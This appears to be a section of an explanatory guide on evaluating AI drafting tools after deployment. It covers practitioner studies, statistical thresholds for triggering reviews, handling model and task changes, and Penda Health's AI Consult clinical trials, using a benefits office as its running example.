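Even teams that did much of this often got stuck afterwards. Seventeen of the 19 described what the paper calls the *results-actionability gap*, which means having evaluation results but not knowing what to change. In one case, a young Black woman who tested a chatbot found it patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this, and they couldn't tell whether to change its tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

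A precise score can be just as hard to use. A low score might be due to the model, the instructions, the document search or a combination. One practitioner asked a team what it would do if its chatbot scored 0.5 on "groundedness" (how well the source documents supported its answers). The best reply was that they would monitor for trends. Nobody answered when the practitioner asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores.

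Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three strategies, based on earlier research and on what the more successful teams did. One is to plan the evaluation while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would detect it and what it could adjust. For document search in the benefits office, the team might write that the search could find an old rule, that markers would detect this by checking the date, and that the team could then replace the document.

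Teams should also record what they learn. Some kept shared logs, held weekly half-hour meetings to update their criteria, and asked experts to explain why an output had failed instead of just marking it wrong. Teams should change one thing at a time and note the date, the effect and whether they kept the change. One practitioner's team often started from scratch because it couldn't isolate the problem.

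The evidence for these strategies is thin. The study relied on practitioners' descriptions of their own work, without observing it, and didn't compare teams that used the strategies with teams that didn't. The GPT-4o update shows that changes that look harmless when tested separately can do harm together, so the office should retest the complete system before it releases several repairs at once.

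The paper's most debatable claim is that vibe checks may be a necessary response to how language models behave, not a stopgap until better measures exist. It argues that models are unpredictable, that people legitimately disagree about what a good output is, and that familiar scores often don't match users' experience. Some vibe checks are also quite systematic. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, considered whether each reply sounded like a real person, and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet.

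The GPT-4o case supports this defence, since informal testers sensed a problem that the measures missed. But they couldn't say how common it was, and their doubts carried little weight against figures. The result also depends on who does the checking, as only an outsider found the chatbot patronising. Some of the difficulty may come from badly defined tasks, since 13 of the 19 practitioners struggled to define what they were measuring. Informal checks are best for discovering what to measure. If a clerk feels that the drafts have become cold, the office can add tone to its rubric and count the replies that fail.

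### When to stop and review

The office can avoid the silence that met the practitioner's question by deciding in advance how many errors will trigger a review. Suppose 4% of replies normally contain an error. The number in a sample of 100 varies by chance, and the probability of exactly k errors is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from 100. Adding this up for every k from 10 upwards gives about 0.7%. If ten or more errors trigger a review, the office will therefore have a false alarm about once in three years.

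But the rule is slow to detect a real problem. If the error rate doubles to 8%, the average sample contains eight errors, and a weekly sample reaches ten only 28% of the time. The office would take 3.6 weeks on average to notice the problem, and would send about 330 extra wrong replies in that time. Marking more replies each week would make detection much faster.

| Replies marked each week | Errors that trigger a review | Chance of a false alarm in a week | Chance of catching a doubling in a week | Hours of marking |
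|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.7% | 28% | 8 |
| 200 | 16 | 0.7% | 54% | 17 |
| 400 | 27 | 0.6% | 85% | 33 |

An office that can't spare 33 hours a week can keep marking 100 replies a week and start a review when the errors from the last four weeks total 27 or more. If the error rate doubles, this rule has at least an 85% chance of triggering a review within four weeks, compared with 73% for the weekly rule.

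Another option is a *cumulative sum*, a method from factory quality control. Each week, the office adds the number of errors to a running score and subtracts 6, which is halfway between the usual 4 and the 8 it worries about. The score never drops below zero, and a score of 5 triggers a review. Three weeks with 8, 7 and 8 errors would take the score from zero to 2, 3 and then 5, although no single week reached ten errors.

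This rule gives a false alarm about once every four years and detects a doubling of the error rate after 3.1 weeks on average. If the error rate rises only to 6%, detection takes about 10 weeks on average, compared with 13 under the weekly rule. These gains are modest, but they require no extra marking.

These figures assume that the usual error rate is 4%. If the office estimated it from 400 replies with 16 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 2.5% to 6.4%. If it is actually 6%, the weekly rule will trigger a review about every 13 weeks even though nothing has changed. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants saw the same two gaps in current practice, a lack of baselines and of "deviation thresholds" that would trigger action.

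The rule should also state what happens next. Within two days, the office might mark another 200 replies from the same week. It would expect about 8 errors if the first result was bad luck and about 16 if the error rate had doubled. If the errors are mostly in one kind of letter, clerks could write those replies themselves until the office finds the cause. Serious errors need a separate rule, because one wrong appeal deadline is enough reason to pause the drafts that mention deadlines.

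### When the system or the work changes

After launch, almost everything around a task can change while its written definition stays the same. Some changes require a new test, and others require a new definition of the task.

| Change | New test? | New definition? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Yes, the whole test set | No |
| The office edits the instructions or documents | Yes, the whole test set | No |
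| More letters of a familiar kind arrive | Only if the test has too few of them | No |
| A benefit rule changes | Yes, with new reference answers | The affected rules only |
| A new kind of letter arrives | Yes, with examples of it | If clerks disagree about the right answer |
| Clerks use the tool for excluded letters | Yes, as a separate task | Yes, or block the use |
| Replies go out without a clerk's signature | Yes | Yes, because errors now reach claimants directly |

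A new test is enough if two clerks using the existing specification would still agree on what a good output is, and an error would still have the same consequences. Otherwise, the office needs to redefine the task before testing it.

The office may not know that the model has changed. OpenAI didn't announce its April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Participants in the NIST workshops also said it was hard to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and check new features before they go live. The office should ask its supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. If it can't get them, it can run the same 50 letters through the model every Monday and investigate when the answers differ by more than they usually do between runs. If it uses an AI grader, it should also retest the grader whenever the grader's underlying model changes.

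A change in the mix of letters can look like a fault in the system. Suppose 10% of replies about overpayments contain an error, compared with 3% of other replies. If overpayment letters grow from 14% to 40% of the post, the overall error rate rises from 4% to almost 6%, even though the system is no worse at answering either kind. The office should compare error rates for each kind of letter before it looks for a fault. Even if it finds none, claimants are still receiving more wrong replies, so the office may want clerks to answer overpayment letters.

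Clerks often use a tool for tasks outside its scope because it worked well on something else. If the drafts are good, someone will eventually paste in an appeal, which the specification excludes. The context brief that Holmes and colleagues propose covers likely uses as well as intended ones, and they suggest comparing successive briefs to see what has changed. The office could update its brief every six months from a sample of clerks' requests to the system. If appeals appear often, the office can block them or treat them as a new task with its own specification and test set.

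Workshop participants pointed out that staff may use AI services on personal accounts, which the organisation can't see, so the sample won't reveal everything. Clerks are more likely to admit to doing this if the office treats it as information about what they need.

### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health's clinics provide one of the most detailed examples of measuring an AI tool in live use. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult checks their notes at set points during a visit, such as when they enter a diagnosis, and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision. Penda and OpenAI, which funded the research, studied 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians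 in each of 15 clinics access to the tool.

As an independent check, 108 physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each visit and picked out specific mistakes from a list, such as a wrong main diagnosis or a missing test, so Penda could see what kinds of error remained. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The drop in treatment errors means roughly one fewer visit with such an error for every 14 visits.

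Penda also measured whether clinicians acted on the warnings. Its "left in red" rate was the share of visits in which the final signal for any part of the visit was still red. The tool ran silently for the other clinicians, so Penda could compare the rate in both groups. At first, it was 35% to 40% in each, so the warnings were changing very little.

Penda then watched clinicians at work and found that responses were often too slow to be useful. It made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% in the main period.

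Ratings would not have revealed the early problem. Clinicians rated only 12.5% of the tool's responses over the whole study, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. Even in the first two weeks, when ratings were lowest, about 87% were positive.

The left-in-red rate also has a weakness, because clinicians can turn a signal green by tailoring what they write to the AI's criteria. Korom and colleagues checked the rate against the physicians' ratings. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment signal stayed red, but also in 34% of those where it ended green. The physicians agreed with one another only a little more than chance would predict (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Visits also took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

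In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had the tool. They analysed 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. An expert panel rated the notes and treatment plans as better with the tool.

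The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The trial offered no extra incentives for following them. Clinicians may therefore have improved too few decisions to affect patients' health, or the effect may have been too small for the trial to detect. The researchers warn that the result applies to one version of the model.

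An organisation's own marking can miss problems that outsiders find. When Penda's quality team audited 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult, it rated none of the advice as unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu and colleagues) reports that an independent panel then reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of those, the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. At a 7.8% rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the panel probably applied a stricter standard than Penda's team, unless the tool or the cases had changed.

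Even independent markers can be misled if they see only the text. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied AI advice at two Nigerian clinics. The health workers were highly satisfied with the advice, and academic physicians who read the notes preferred the plans written with it. But physicians who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. This is another reason for the benefits office to look up what later happened to some of the claims it sampled.

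### What users should see

Clerks who sign AI drafts need to know where the errors are. If the office announces only that 96% of replies are correct, clerks may check less, as an AI reviewer did in Lijo's experiment when its instructions understated the error rate. The office should instead break the figure down by the kinds of letter that clerks handle and tell them what to look for. A notice for October might include this table.

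| Kind of letter | Replies marked | Replies with an error | Likely range | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayments | 60 | 6 (10%) | 5% to 20% | The dates of the overpayment |
| Household changes | 50 | 4 (8%) | 3% to 19% | Who has moved in or out |
| Everything else | 320 | 7 (2%) | 1% to 4% | Any question left unanswered |

These figures describe replies after clerks had checked them, so the notice should also give the error rate of the original drafts. A clerk who knew only that 2% of finished replies were wrong might conclude that the drafts hardly needed checking, even though colleagues had corrected many of them. Each figure should carry a date and the system version, because it may no longer apply after an update.

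The notice should list known weak cases even when there are too few to calculate a rate. For example, it might warn that the system confuses claimants who share a name and address, such as a father and son. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI promised to explain known limitations when it announced updates to ChatGPT.

Clerks should also learn what happened to the problems they reported. Penda's clinical leaders used real cases in training sessions to show clinicians how acting on a red warning had improved a patient's care. The office could tell clerks that it replaced the old list of payment rates on 3 October, and that errors caused by the old list fell from 8 in 500 replies to 1 in the next 500. It should also tell them about fixes that failed. If a new instruction about household changes made no difference, clerks need to know that they still have to check those drafts line by line.
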